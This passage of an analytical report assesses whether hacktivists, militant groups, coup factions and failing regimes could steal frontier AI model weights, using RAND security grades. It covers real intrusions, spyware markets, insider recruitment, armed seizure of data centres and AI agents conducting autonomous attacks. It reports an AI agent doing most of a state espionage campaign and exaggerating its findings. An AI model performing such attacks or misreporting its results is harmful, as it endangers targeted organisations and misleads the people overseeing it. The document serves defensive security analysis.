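In January 2022, as Russian troops were arriving in Belarus before the invasion of Ukraine, the group attacked the state railway. It encrypted some of the railway's servers, databases and workstations, and offered to unlock them if Russian troops left and Lukashenko freed 50 political prisoners. SecurityWeek's *Belarus Hacktivists Target Railway in Anti-Russia Effort* quotes the group's spokesperson, Yuliana Shemetovets, as saying that the hackers had first gained access only in December, and that they had reached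 the signalling system but left it alone for safety reasons.

Neither demand was met. Schrijver and Ducheine, in *Cyber-enabled influence operations*, call the effect on the troop movements marginal, since the attack disrupted ticket sales and daily work but the trains mostly kept running. Other accounts describe a larger effect. A former railway employee told Bloomberg Businessweek, in *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (2022), that hacking and physical sabotage together held up Russian equipment for a week in March. Schrijver and Ducheine's judgement is safer, because the larger claims come mainly from people who supported the attack.

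How far the hackers got into the network is more relevant to weight theft than how many trains they stopped. The security company SentinelOne could not confirm the encryption, but it thought the group's screenshots showed that someone had gained privileged access to the railway's network. If Shemetovets is right about the signalling, the group reached the most dangerous part of the network less than two months after first getting in.

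That November the group announced that it had taken more than two terabytes of emails and documents from Roskomnadzor, Russia's internet censor. A frontier model is about the same size. Roskomnadzor admitted the breach but blamed a previously unknown flaw, or zero-day. The agency may have said this to avoid admitting carelessness, but if it was telling the truth, the Cyber-Partisans had at least one zero-day.

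### Aeroflot: a large company with a careless contractor

On 28 July 2025 the Cyber-Partisans and a Ukrainian group called Silent Crow shut down the computer systems of Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline. Meduza's *Assessing Aeroflot’s aftermath* (2025) reports that the airline cancelled 108 flights that day, about 42 percent of its schedule, and that one analyst thought the damage could reach $50 million. Russian prosecutors confirmed that the cause was a cyberattack (Paganini, 2025, *Pro-Ukraine hacktivists claim cyberattack on Russian Airline Aeroflot*).

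The hackers had entered through Bakka Soft, a small company that helped develop Aeroflot's apps. Meduza's *How Ukrainian and Belarusian hackers wreaked havoc on Russia's flagship airline* (2025), which summarises an investigation by the Russian news outlet The Bell, says defenders found them in Bakka Soft's network in January and removed them. Nobody tightened security afterwards, and the hackers came back in May. From there they reached Aeroflot's own systems and eventually started a process meant to erase about 10,000 computers.

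The hackers succeeded when they tried again because Aeroflot and its contractors had expelled them without fixing the weakness. Repeated attempts would be much more dangerous to an AI company that responded to an intrusion in the same way.

Silent Crow and the Cyber-Partisans said they spent about a year inside the airline's network and copied 22 terabytes, eleven times the size of a two-terabyte model. Copying that much over a year would require an average speed of less than 6 megabits a second, slow enough to escape notice on such a busy network. The claim is hard to check because the hackers published only a little over three gigabytes of data, alongside screenshots, recordings and internal documents. This proves that they took something, but it is a tiny part of the total. The Bell also reported that they were inside for only a few months before the attack.

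The Aeroflot attack may make movements look more capable than they are without a state's help. It isn't public which group did what, and nobody outside Silent Crow seems to know who its members are. They could be volunteers or work for a Ukrainian intelligence service. The Cyber-Partisans are better known, with a spokesperson and a long record. In 2022 one of their members denied that any government controlled or financed the group, and it has since passed stolen data to Ukrainian intelligence, according to The Record's *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war*.

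### Weak targets and friends on the inside

The Cyber-Partisans' victims made many mistakes that a competent technology company would avoid. The railway was still using Windows XP, an operating system from 2001, and Schrijver and Ducheine think the hackers may have got in when an employee downloaded a doctored tool for running pirated software. At Aeroflot, the Cyber-Partisans said they had used a director's password that had not changed since 2022. The airline's contractors concluded that some of its servers lacked two-factor login, according to The Record's *Russia’s flagship airline hacked through little-known tech vendor, according to new report*.

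Anthropic's published controls cover most of these weaknesses, so the group would need a different way in.

But Aeroflot spent $10.8 million on cybersecurity in 2024, slightly more than RAND's budget for a whole OC4 operation, and its contractors included Kaspersky Lab, one of Russia's best-known security companies. Two departments split the money, each with its own contractors, and a small software supplier still had remote access to the network. AI companies have suppliers too. The contractors who reached Claude Mythos Preview and the start-up that entered Anthropic's business systems both got in through outside platforms. Entering through a supplier is the part of the Cyber-Partisans' method most likely to work again, although the intruders did not get near the weights in either case.

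The role of sympathisers is harder to assess. In 2021 the group said that disaffected members of the security forces had helped it. It also worked with ByPol, an organisation of former police officers opposed to Lukashenko. Their documented help came mostly after the hacking. They identified voices on the recordings, checked that files were genuine and explained how the ministry worked. No public account describes a sympathiser giving the group access to the railway or Aeroflot. The group may simply be protecting its helpers, since a Belarusian official named as one would go to prison or worse.

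Even without such help, the Cyber-Partisans knew their targets well. They had grown up in Belarus, spoke the same languages as their targets' staff, and had worked in the local technology industry. They would lose most of this advantage against a company in San Francisco. If they attacked one, they could also lose donations, their spokesperson's home in New York, and the goodwill of the countries that shelter them. The movement with the best hackers therefore has unusually strong reasons not to attack American companies.

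Public evidence may understate the abilities of Belarus's Cyber Partisans. Their spokesperson, Shemetovets, told Euromaidan Press in *Inside Belarus’ Cyber Partisans* (2025) that the group's most successful hacks have to stay secret to protect its access to enemy networks. A spokesperson has an incentive to say this, but a sensible hacking group would also keep such hacks secret.

### What money does not buy

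Money is not enough, since the richest movements do not have the best hackers. Researchers at King's College London estimated the Islamic State's 2014 income at up to $1.9 billion, and a United Nations panel found that the Houthis diverted at least $1.8 billion in state revenue in 2019. American officials have put Iran's support at about $700 million a year for Hezbollah and up to $100 million for Hamas and other Palestinian groups. The Cyber-Partisans, by contrast, live on donations, many of them in cryptocurrency.

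The budget for a single theft isn't what holds the Houthis or Hamas back. RAND assumes a budget of up to $1 million for an OC3 operation, which the Houthis could have covered with about five hours' revenue in 2019. The $10 million for an OC4 operation would have taken them two days. For Hamas, that $10 million would be a serious expense, but not an impossible one.

The Islamic State is the clearest example. In its highest-earning year it may have taken in more than twice what North Korea allegedly spends on hacking, yet its best-documented theft was a list of 1,300 names stolen by one volunteer, Ferizi. It needed the money for fighters and for the towns it governed, and it held those towns for only a few years. It also had little to offer skilled programmers, who could earn a good salary elsewhere without risking an air strike or the 20-year American prison sentence that Ferizi received.

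RAND's OC3 budget comes to $200,000 per person-year if ten people work for six months. That would be a decent wage for a good hacker in most countries, but spending it all on wages would leave nothing for servers, tools or extra pay for the danger of working for a movement that many governments call terrorist. Some groups buy tools they cannot build, as Sudan's Rapid Support Forces reportedly did with commercial spyware.

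The Cyber-Partisans recruited programmers who already hated the government and would work for nothing. Donations later allowed some core members to quit their jobs. In 2022 the group had about 60 members. Only about ten did the hacking, and the rest wrote tools and sorted stolen data. By 2024 Shemetovets counted 30 core members and nearly 70 volunteers. That roughly matches RAND's OC4 headcount of 100, but most members were not experienced hackers or spies, and the group could not assign all of them to one theft.

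Recruiting is slow because every newcomer could be a spy. The group told The Record that agents of Belarus's KGB had tried to join by posing as computer specialists, and that checking a new member can take up to six months. The group also keeps its members ignorant of one another's work, so someone may write a program for an attack without knowing its target, according to The Record's *How Belarusian hacktivists are using digital tools to fight back*. These precautions protect the group if the police catch a member, but they would make it harder to coordinate a theft through several layers of defence.

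Keeping access to other people's networks also takes constant work. Shemetovets compares it to holding a front line and says the group would probably lose some access if it took a week off. Even a rich movement cannot quickly buy this kind of infrastructure.

### Does OC3 fit?

RAND puts "well-resourced terrorist organizations" in OC3, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept them there in 2026. The table applies the five questions to each movement. Each grade is a judgement about the best single operation that movement could probably mount alone against an AI company.

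| | Hamas | Hezbollah | Houthis | Islamic State at its height | Cyber-Partisans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Some able malware writers | An experienced team, if Lebanese Cedar is its own | A few developers | A handful of known volunteers | About ten hackers in 2022, dozens of helpers |
| Time | More than a decade, with interruptions | More than a decade | Years | A few years, under attack | Since 2020 |
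| Money | $1 million easily, $10 million with difficulty | $10 million easily | $10 million easily | $10 million easily | Donations; amount unknown |
| Infrastructure | Phone and Windows spyware, fake profiles | Own malware and long-held access, with the same doubt | Phone spyware on poorly protected servers | Almost none | Adapted tools, access to many networks |
| State resources | Little use abroad | Shelter in parts of Lebanon | A capital and its telephone network | Little use abroad | Refuge abroad, advice from former police |
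| Likely grade | Strong OC2 or weak OC3 | OC3 or unknown | OC2 | OC2 at most | OC3 |

RAND's OC3 label overstates what these four terrorist or rebel organisations can do. Hezbollah may be the one clear exception, but that depends on an uncertain attribution. The Cyber-Partisans fit the label better, although they are not well-resourced and are not usually considered terrorists outside Lukashenko's courts. However, RAND's grades are upper limits, and OC3 fits all five groups as an upper limit.

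Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis have had Iranian support, probably including training, so some of the skill shown in the table may not be their own. A movement could have a better team than its known campaigns suggest, but the Houthis would be unlikely to hold such a team back while using one that leaves its logs open.

None of the five looks like an OC4 attacker. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, the Cyber-Partisans or Lebanese Cedar would have some chance of stealing frontier weights. Their chance would probably be smaller than a top criminal gang's, because neither has shown that it can get through several layers of good defence. The Houthis and the Islamic State would most likely have failed at the second stage, even if they had managed the first.

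### Coup factions: the state's hackers, but not its protection

*Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020, and that high-ranking officers were the largest group of leaders. A plotter of that rank could command part of an intelligence service, perhaps even its hackers.

In principle, a coup faction is better equipped than any rebel movement, because the state already pays for the people, servers, zero-days and legal cover. But the faction has to hide its plans from the rest of the state, and it cannot ask the signals agency for a wiretap without explaining why, or move $10 million without someone's signature. Rulers who fear coups also often divide their security services so that each can watch the others.

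Coup plotters have good reason to worry about being caught. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, has recorded 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026. Of these, 472 succeeded, 408 were attempted and failed, and 281, almost a quarter, were conspiracies that never got as far as an attempt. The real proportion may be higher, because governments do not announce every plot they break up.

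Stealing weights would bring more people into the secret. A plot with a 5 percent chance of discovery each month has a 74 percent chance of going undiscovered for the six months that an OC3 theft might take. If ten hackers and their activity abroad raise the monthly risk to 10 percent, that chance falls to 53 percent. These rates are invented for illustration, but few plotters would accept a drop anywhere near that large to steal a model they could rent or download.

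A faction leader who runs the state's hacking unit could get around this by ordering the theft as official business. The hackers would not need to know about the coup, and the operation would look like ordinary spying. The leader would then only have to keep a secret copy. This is the most plausible way for a coup faction to get frontier weights, but it depends on the skill of the state's intelligence service. Most countries that have coups are poor, and their services are probably closer in skill to Syria's than to North Korea's. The leader's superiors would also know about the weights and might ask where they were kept.

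Once a coup starts, the plotters have no time to steal model weights. The political scientists Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, which suggests how quickly these contests are usually decided. Many end much sooner. In Bolivia in June 2024, troops withdrew from the main square of La Paz about three hours after occupying it, and Turkey's plotters had largely lost by the morning after they moved in July 2016. Even hackers who already had access to the weights would have to copy them in a week when their commanders wanted every loyal specialist working on the capital's phones and television stations.

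About half of attempted coups succeed. *Coups and regimes* counts 245 successes in 491 attempts since 1950 in Powell and Thyne's data. The winners then control the whole intelligence service, and they have months or years to use it if they stay in power and do not purge the people who know how to hack. They are now a government, and whether they can carry out a theft that was out of reach during the coup depends on how good that service is.

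## Could hired hackers, a recruited insider or armed seizure make up for missing skill?

A ministry or movement without good hackers can hire some, recruit someone who works at an AI company, or send soldiers to take the machines. All of these have worked against easier targets. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have been a regime's militia, a partner in a coup and one side in a civil war. They have reportedly bought foreign spyware and seized data centres.

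### What the hacking market sells

Criminal hackers specialise, so a buyer can get many of the tools and logins needed for an intrusion separately. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) describes state hackers buying malware and stolen passwords from criminals, because this can cost less than building their own tools and makes spying look like ordinary crime. In 2021 Russia's foreign intelligence service got into European organisations with logins that probably came from someone else's password-stealing campaign.

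The cheapest item is a way into a company's network. KELA, an Israeli security company, examined more than 1,000 such offers from the year to June 2021 and found a median price of $1,000. Sellers mostly offer access to whatever they have already broken into, so someone who wants one particular company has to wait or advertise. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a forum user in 2024 asking for access to Dutch and French organisations and offering 2 to 5 percent extra for hospitals. A similar advertisement seeking access to Anthropic would attract swindlers, and probably the police and security researchers who read these forums. Even a genuine seller would supply only the first stage of the theft.

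Zero-days are much more expensive. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys and resells them, offered up to $3 million for a way to break into the Chrome browser. RAND uses a lower illustrative price of $500,000 each. Fifty zero-days, the low end of Nevo's estimate of a useful stock, would cost $25 million at RAND's price and $150 million at Crowdfense's top price, compared with $10 million for an entire OC4 operation. Flaws in less popular products are cheaper, but the buyer still has to find someone selling the right ones.

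Some of the best hacking tools reach the market. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, admitted selling eight secret hacking components to a Russian broker for about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. A regime friendly with Moscow might be able to buy from a broker like that, but the Islamic State could not.

Other groups sell the whole operation. *Highly skilled & well-funded* (McClurg, 2021) describes two that the security company BlackBerry investigated. CostaRicto wrote its own backdoor and hid its servers behind layers of other machines, while Bahamut used zero-days and hundreds of new malicious programs. McClurg worked for BlackBerry, which had an interest in making these groups sound formidable, but custom tools and zero-days are still signs of skill. Either group could probably have run an OC3 operation.

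The Houthis might therefore rise from OC2 to OC3 by spending about $1 million on hiring hackers. Hiring would not easily get anyone to OC4, because no known hacking group also offers spies and state powers for hire.

The buyer also has to find sellers who deliver. In 2019 researchers from the University of California San Diego and Google posed as customers of 27 services that offered to break into email accounts. Only five launched an attack. The services were at the cheap end of the market, but buyers at the expensive end can't sue a seller who fails to deliver either.

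### Sudan's two purchases

Sudan's intelligence service paid the Italian company Hacking Team €960,000 in 2012 for software that could take over a person's computer or phone, according to internal records that The Intercept (2015) examined. That is roughly the budget RAND assigns to an entire OC3 operation. In January 2014, a Hacking Team engineer who was training the Sudanese users reported that 90 percent of them had trouble typing a username and moving a mouse. Ten months later, after a United Nations panel began asking about the sale, the company cut off the service.

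The evidence for the RSF's purchase is less direct. European Press Prize's *Flight of the Predator*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports and its partners, traced a private jet that flew from Cyprus to Khartoum in May 2022 and stayed for 45 minutes. Three sources said it was carrying surveillance technology for the RSF. An RSF commander said the force then smuggled the equipment to Darfur to keep the army from seizing it. The reporters linked the jet to Intellexa, the company behind the phone spyware Predator. Intellexa did not answer their questions.

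The price the RSF paid is not public. A leaked proposal from about a month later offered an expanded version of Predator for $8 million, or four-fifths of an OC4 budget. That price covered ten targets at a time and 100 successful infections in total.

Predator can turn a phone into a listening device. Like Hamas's phone spyware, it could reveal a lot about an AI company's staff without reaching the weights. In an experiment cited by RAND, researchers worked out passwords from a phone recording of typing, so Predator might pick up a password too. But a password alone would not get past Anthropic's login controls. The spyware would be most useful for choosing an employee to bribe or blackmail, such as one who looks after the weights and is in debt.

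### Sellers who refuse, leak or resell

A government in trouble is a less attractive customer. Hacking Team's chief executive, David Vincenzetti, wrote in an email that he was sceptical about a possible deal in Libya because the country was "a failed state". But money could outweigh doubts about a customer. The Intercept reports that the company suspended Ethiopia's account when careless use exposed its software, then reinstated it after one manager pointed out that "700k is a relevant sum".

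Sanctions have not closed the spyware market. Recorded Future's *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified* (2025) found signs of Predator spyware in several countries despite American sanctions on Intellexa, which sells it. One suspected user is in Mozambique, which has been fighting an insurgency since 2017.

Customers also depend on the seller to keep their secrets. In 2015 a hacker stole more than 400 gigabytes of data from Hacking Team, and about 80 percent of its spyware's source code ended up online, according to CCDCOE's *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)*. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) analysed a leak from Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware. On the day Amnesty published, Google announced warnings to several hundred accounts that Predator's users had probably targeted. If an AI engineer received such a warning, the engineer's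 employer would know that someone was interested in its staff.

Hired hackers who stole frontier weights would have a strong reason to cheat their client. The file might be worth far more to a rival developer than their agreed $1 million fee, and they could deliver it to the client and still sell a second copy. This would not matter much to a client who only wanted to use the model, but a ruler hoping to trade the weights for money or asylum would have to compete with the hackers.

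A team good enough to steal weights also has better ways to make money. North Korea's hackers, for example, didn't need a buyer for the cryptocurrency they stole from Bybit. A government can offer criminals protection from arrest, which private clients can't, but that protection is worth little if the government may be gone in six months.

### Four insider cases

An insider already has the access that hired hackers would have to gain, and RAND counts even a lone insider as OC3. The table compares four cases at technology companies. None involves a collapsing government or a rebel movement, and I know of no public case at an AI company that does.

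| Case | Who recruited the insider | Payment | What was taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2014–15 | An aide to the Saudi prince Mohammed bin Salman, according to prosecutors | $300,000 and a luxury watch for one employee; the other's reward is unclear | Private data about Twitter users |
| North Korean remote workers | Their own government | Salaries from the companies they deceived | Mostly wages, sometimes code or technical files |
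| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–23 | No known recruiter; a Beijing start-up offered a job | About $14,800 a month offered | More than 2,000 pages of AI trade secrets |
| OpenAI engineer, 2026 | None proved | None alleged in the charge | No known loss of weights, code or customer data |

The Twitter case is the best example of how quickly an insider can get results. Prosecutors said that Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, met the Saudi aide in Washington in May 2015 and began looking up users' private data within a week of returning to San Francisco. He allegedly went through more than 6,000 accounts over the next six months, although his job gave him no reason to. He flew to Saudi Arabia soon after Twitter confronted him, so no court has tested the allegations. A jury convicted the other employee, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022.

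North Korea places its programmers in companies by having them apply for remote jobs under false identities. Helpers in the United States look after the laptops that employers send them. Christina Chapman, a helper in Arizona, pleaded guilty over a scheme that reached more than 300 American companies and brought in about $17 million. Prosecutors have also accused one remote worker of taking restricted files from a California defence contractor that develops AI equipment. Anthropic reported in a filing that it too had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

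Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent about a year uploading confidential files to a personal account while discussing a job at one Chinese company and founding another. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres but did not include a frontier model's weights. If the files were plain text, 2,000 pages of them would be about 6 megabytes, roughly one 300,000th of the size of a two-terabyte model. The case is good evidence that an employee can steal secrets from a leading AI company for months, but weaker evidence that the same method would work for weights.

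The OpenAI case is the most recent and the least certain. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, was arrested on 9 October 2026 and accused of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage, says he pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

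Prosecutors cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reports that this person was allegedly recruiting him for a job on an AI project in Saudi Arabia. A job offer is not evidence of spying. In November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond after the defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not necessarily complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

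Even if the accusation is true, a microphone in a meeting room can record plans and research ideas but not two terabytes of weights.

### Could a losing side recruit someone?

A losing side would struggle to bribe AI company employees because they are paid so well. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, more than RAND's whole OC3 budget. A bribe also has to make up for the risk of prison. But Williams sold secrets for $1.3 million despite holding a senior job, and Abouammo did so for much less. Contractors and data-centre technicians earn less than researchers, though they should also have less access to the weights.

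Recruiting an insider who believes in a cause can cost less than bribing one. RAND gives the example of Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba for well over a decade. Although Cuba is poor, it was able to recruit her because she opposed US policy in Central America. A popular rebel movement might also find a sympathetic insider, but few engineers in San Francisco would risk prison to save a dictator who was already losing.

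Recruiters can lie about who they are, which helps unpopular groups. RAND warns that a recruiter can pose as someone who shares the employee's views, for example that AI companies should be more open or that AI should advance more slowly. A militia with a convincing recruiter could therefore approach an engineer as a transparency campaigner. An engineer who believed the story might prefer to publish the weights, which would make them available to everyone, including the militia.

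A failing regime has an advantage over most rebels in making threats, because an engineer's parents or siblings may live within reach of its police. RAND lists threats against relatives among the ways attackers can force someone to cooperate, and notes that even minor criminals can threaten a person's safety. But the engineer may stall if the regime looks likely to fall, and may go to the company or the FBI for help. Most employees from such countries are not security risks, and many left to escape the government that would be threatening them. If a company treated them all as suspects, they would be less likely to report a threat.

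Access to insiders is harder to buy at short notice. Hezbollah has had at least one trained operative in a suitable profession. Alexei Saab was a software engineer in New Jersey, and an American court sentenced him to 12 years in prison in 2023. Prosecutors accused him of scouting possible targets for attacks, not of stealing technology. His case makes it more plausible that a movement could have someone in the industry, but few people in the industry have access to frontier weights. RAND's experts also gave OC3 groups little chance of getting an agent hired.

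When time is short, a regime is better off using an insider than hacking if it already has a willing employee in the right job, but finding one may take years.

### What one employee can take

The danger from an insider depends on what their job lets them do. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 20 people to copy the weights, up to 100 others to run their own code on the weights with limited output, and 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

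Limiting how much data each employee can extract can make a single recruited insider nearly useless to a thief. RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need about 167 years to remove a two-terabyte model. Fifty people together would need a little over three years, or four months for a tenth of the file. A company would therefore also need a limit on total output, which RAND suggests setting below 1 percent of the weights' size per year.

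A large file offers less protection against someone with physical access to the machine. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and a fast one could hold a complete copy within about half an hour. Network limits that protect the weights from hackers would not stop an employee from copying them this way, which is why RAND's isolated network also has its external connections disabled and includes checks to stop storage devices entering or leaving the room.

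Requiring a second person's approval makes recruitment much harder. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 percent of the people a recruiter approaches would agree to help, 20 percent would report the approach, and the rest would refuse and say nothing. If one report ends the operation, the recruiter has a 20 percent chance of finding one accomplice before being reported, but only a 4 percent chance of finding two. An insider might instead trick a colleague into approving a request, so the rule helps most when the second person checks what they are approving.

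The companies are also hiring people who know how spies recruit. Constantin reports that Anthropic has hired former US intelligence staff to watch for internal risks, and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put an FBI veteran in charge of corporate security. OpenAI has also separated its public and private meeting rooms. The recording device incident suggests that such measures are useful but limited. According to the complaint, the accused engineer was near the restricted room about six times in September without permission to use it, and the room had no camera when the device was installed. But OpenAI found the device within days and identified a suspect soon afterwards.

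These defences should stop most insiders acting alone if the companies apply them to every copy of the weights, but the reported shortfalls at SL3 make it doubtful that they do. A recruited employee is therefore the most realistic shortcut, especially one working with hackers who can take over a second person's account.

### Taking the machines by force

The low scores RAND's experts gave armed break-ins and military takeovers make sense for an attack on a data centre in a peaceful foreign country, but at home a coup faction or failing regime may have thousands of soldiers. RAND notes that on the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, the army sent armed men into data centres across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. In February 2024, the RSF reportedly took over telephone companies' data centres in Khartoum shortly before a communications blackout across much of Sudan.

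Soldiers who capture a data centre can use it to shut down a network without knowing much about computers, but they can steal a frontier model from it only if the model's weights are there. AI companies do not publish a full list of where they keep their weights, but a data centre that runs a model must have a copy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have no public cloud regions in Syria, Yemen, Sudan, Myanmar or Libya. A company may let customers in one country use a model that runs in another, so a model being available in a country does not prove that its weights are there.

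The Persian Gulf is a more worrying location. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the first part due in 2026. The United Arab Emirates has a stable government, but it is within range of Iranian and Houthi weapons. In March 2026 Amazon reported that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. Drones can't retrieve data from a server, so to steal the weights the Houthis would have to land troops, hold the building and get the data out before Emirati or American forces arrived.

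Since 2025 Google has offered certain Gemini models on hardware that governments and companies can keep in their own buildings, even with no internet connection. If one of those customers were in a country that later collapsed, a faction could capture a copy of the weights without crossing a border. Google uses encryption and protected hardware to keep customers from reading the weights, which would also hinder a captor.

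Attackers who seize only encrypted disks gain almost nothing. If the 256-bit key is stored elsewhere, trying every possible key would take around 10^45 years, even at a trillion trillion guesses a second. An on-site technician may not have the key either, so threatening one may achieve nothing. The attackers could hold the staff hostage and demand the key from the company, but they would then be negotiating very publicly.

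Encryption protects the weights less while a model is running, because ordinary chips have to decrypt them first. Specialists can sometimes recover data from a machine's memory, though a large model is spread over many chips and the company may be able to shut them down remotely. *Confidential computing*, which protects data inside the processor while it is in use, makes recovering the weights harder. RAND thought it was not ready for production in mid-2024 but recommended it for SL4. Tamper-resistant hardware would also defeat most attackers below OC4, so a group that seized the machines would still need the technical skill it lacked.

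Secret access is more dangerous than a raid, because a raid alerts the company to stop sending decryption keys. RAND warns that encryption alone does not stop someone who can reach a machine, plant a device or program, and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data. A government that still controls the area around a data centre could try this with the help of local staff.

The captors would still have the hardware. If they could find engineers and electricity, they could probably erase the servers and run a free open-weight model on them, which would give them a capable AI system without the stolen weights.

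## How far do AI hacking tools lower the bar?

A group with a capable AI model, free or rented, can also use it to attempt the theft. When Nevo and colleagues published their experts' scores in 2024, AI models could do little serious hacking on their own. Models can now run as *agents*, programs that use software tools and work through long tasks by themselves, and agents can break into simulated company networks. If agents can do the work of dozens of specialists, an OC3 team may be able to run something close to an OC4 operation, and defences designed to stop OC3 teams may fail against it.

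### From chatbots to agents

RAND's own tests show how quickly this changed. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave people, some with a background in security, eight hours to solve hacking puzzles using the chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage, and the participants almost never solved the harder puzzles.

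In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers gave it no real hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

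Sperisen and colleagues think novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. A company that installs updates promptly is a harder target. The puzzles also had no defenders, so the researchers want future tests to include people who try to detect and stop the attack.

### Zero Energy

AISI published the results of a much harder test on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer's network more than most test targets do.

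In its earlier simulations, AISI planted a weak route for models to find, but it did not do so in this one. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

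A run costs $168, so RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 would pay for five attempts and its OC3 budget of $1 million for almost 6,000. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models also formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools rather than only repeating known techniques, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before.

Three conditions made the test easier than a real theft:

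- AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to them in public use.
- The network had automated security controls, but no staff were watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after a first break-in.

The error means that the test mostly covered the second stage of a theft, moving through the network. Rich companies with good security are supposed to be strongest at that stage, so the result is still bad news for them. But the test had no defenders, so it could not show whether the models would have been detected, and someone stealing weights may have to avoid detection for days while the file copies.

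Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test may be able to do more than the test required.

Tests on real products show clearer limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had the model look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. In a separate set of 22 short tasks, some of which involved avoiding detection, it solved 20 at least once.

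### Thirty targets in one campaign

State hackers used AI agents against real targets more than a year before the Zero Energy test. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

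Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate. The hackers chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The software was mostly free tools that security testers use, which the hackers connected with a program they had written.

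If AI does 80 to 90 percent of the work, ten people can accomplish as much as 50 to 100 could without it. That would give an OC3 team the equivalent of half to all of RAND's OC4 headcount. This estimate is generous, because the hundred people in an OC4 operation include spies and people who carry out physical operations, and because the work the AI does may be the easier part.

The hackers were also state-backed professionals who knew which targets to choose and how to divide an attack into tasks that each looked harmless. They had to check Claude's work, because it sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have logins that did not work. A less skilled team might have missed these errors. Later models may make fewer of them, but the campaign is stronger evidence that AI makes good hackers more productive than evidence that it replaces them.

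### An attempt to measure the difference by grade

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate how much AI adds at each of RAND's five grades. They described nine kinds of attack, from an OC1 amateur's fake emails to OC5 espionage. For each one, they estimated the yearly damage with and without AI by multiplying four numbers:

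yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They then split the chance of success into the chance of completing each step, such as getting in and moving through the network. They multiplied these chances together because an attack succeeds only if every step does. The researchers asked experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty.

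The best AI of late 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine cases. The estimate rose most for fake emails from OC1 attackers, because AI was already good at writing personal messages and researching their recipients. Otherwise, an attacker's grade had no clear relation to how much AI helped. The estimates fell for OC5 espionage and for OC3 attacks on large companies using ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The researchers attributed these drops partly to the friction of using unreliable tools and partly to a flaw in how they had collected the estimates.

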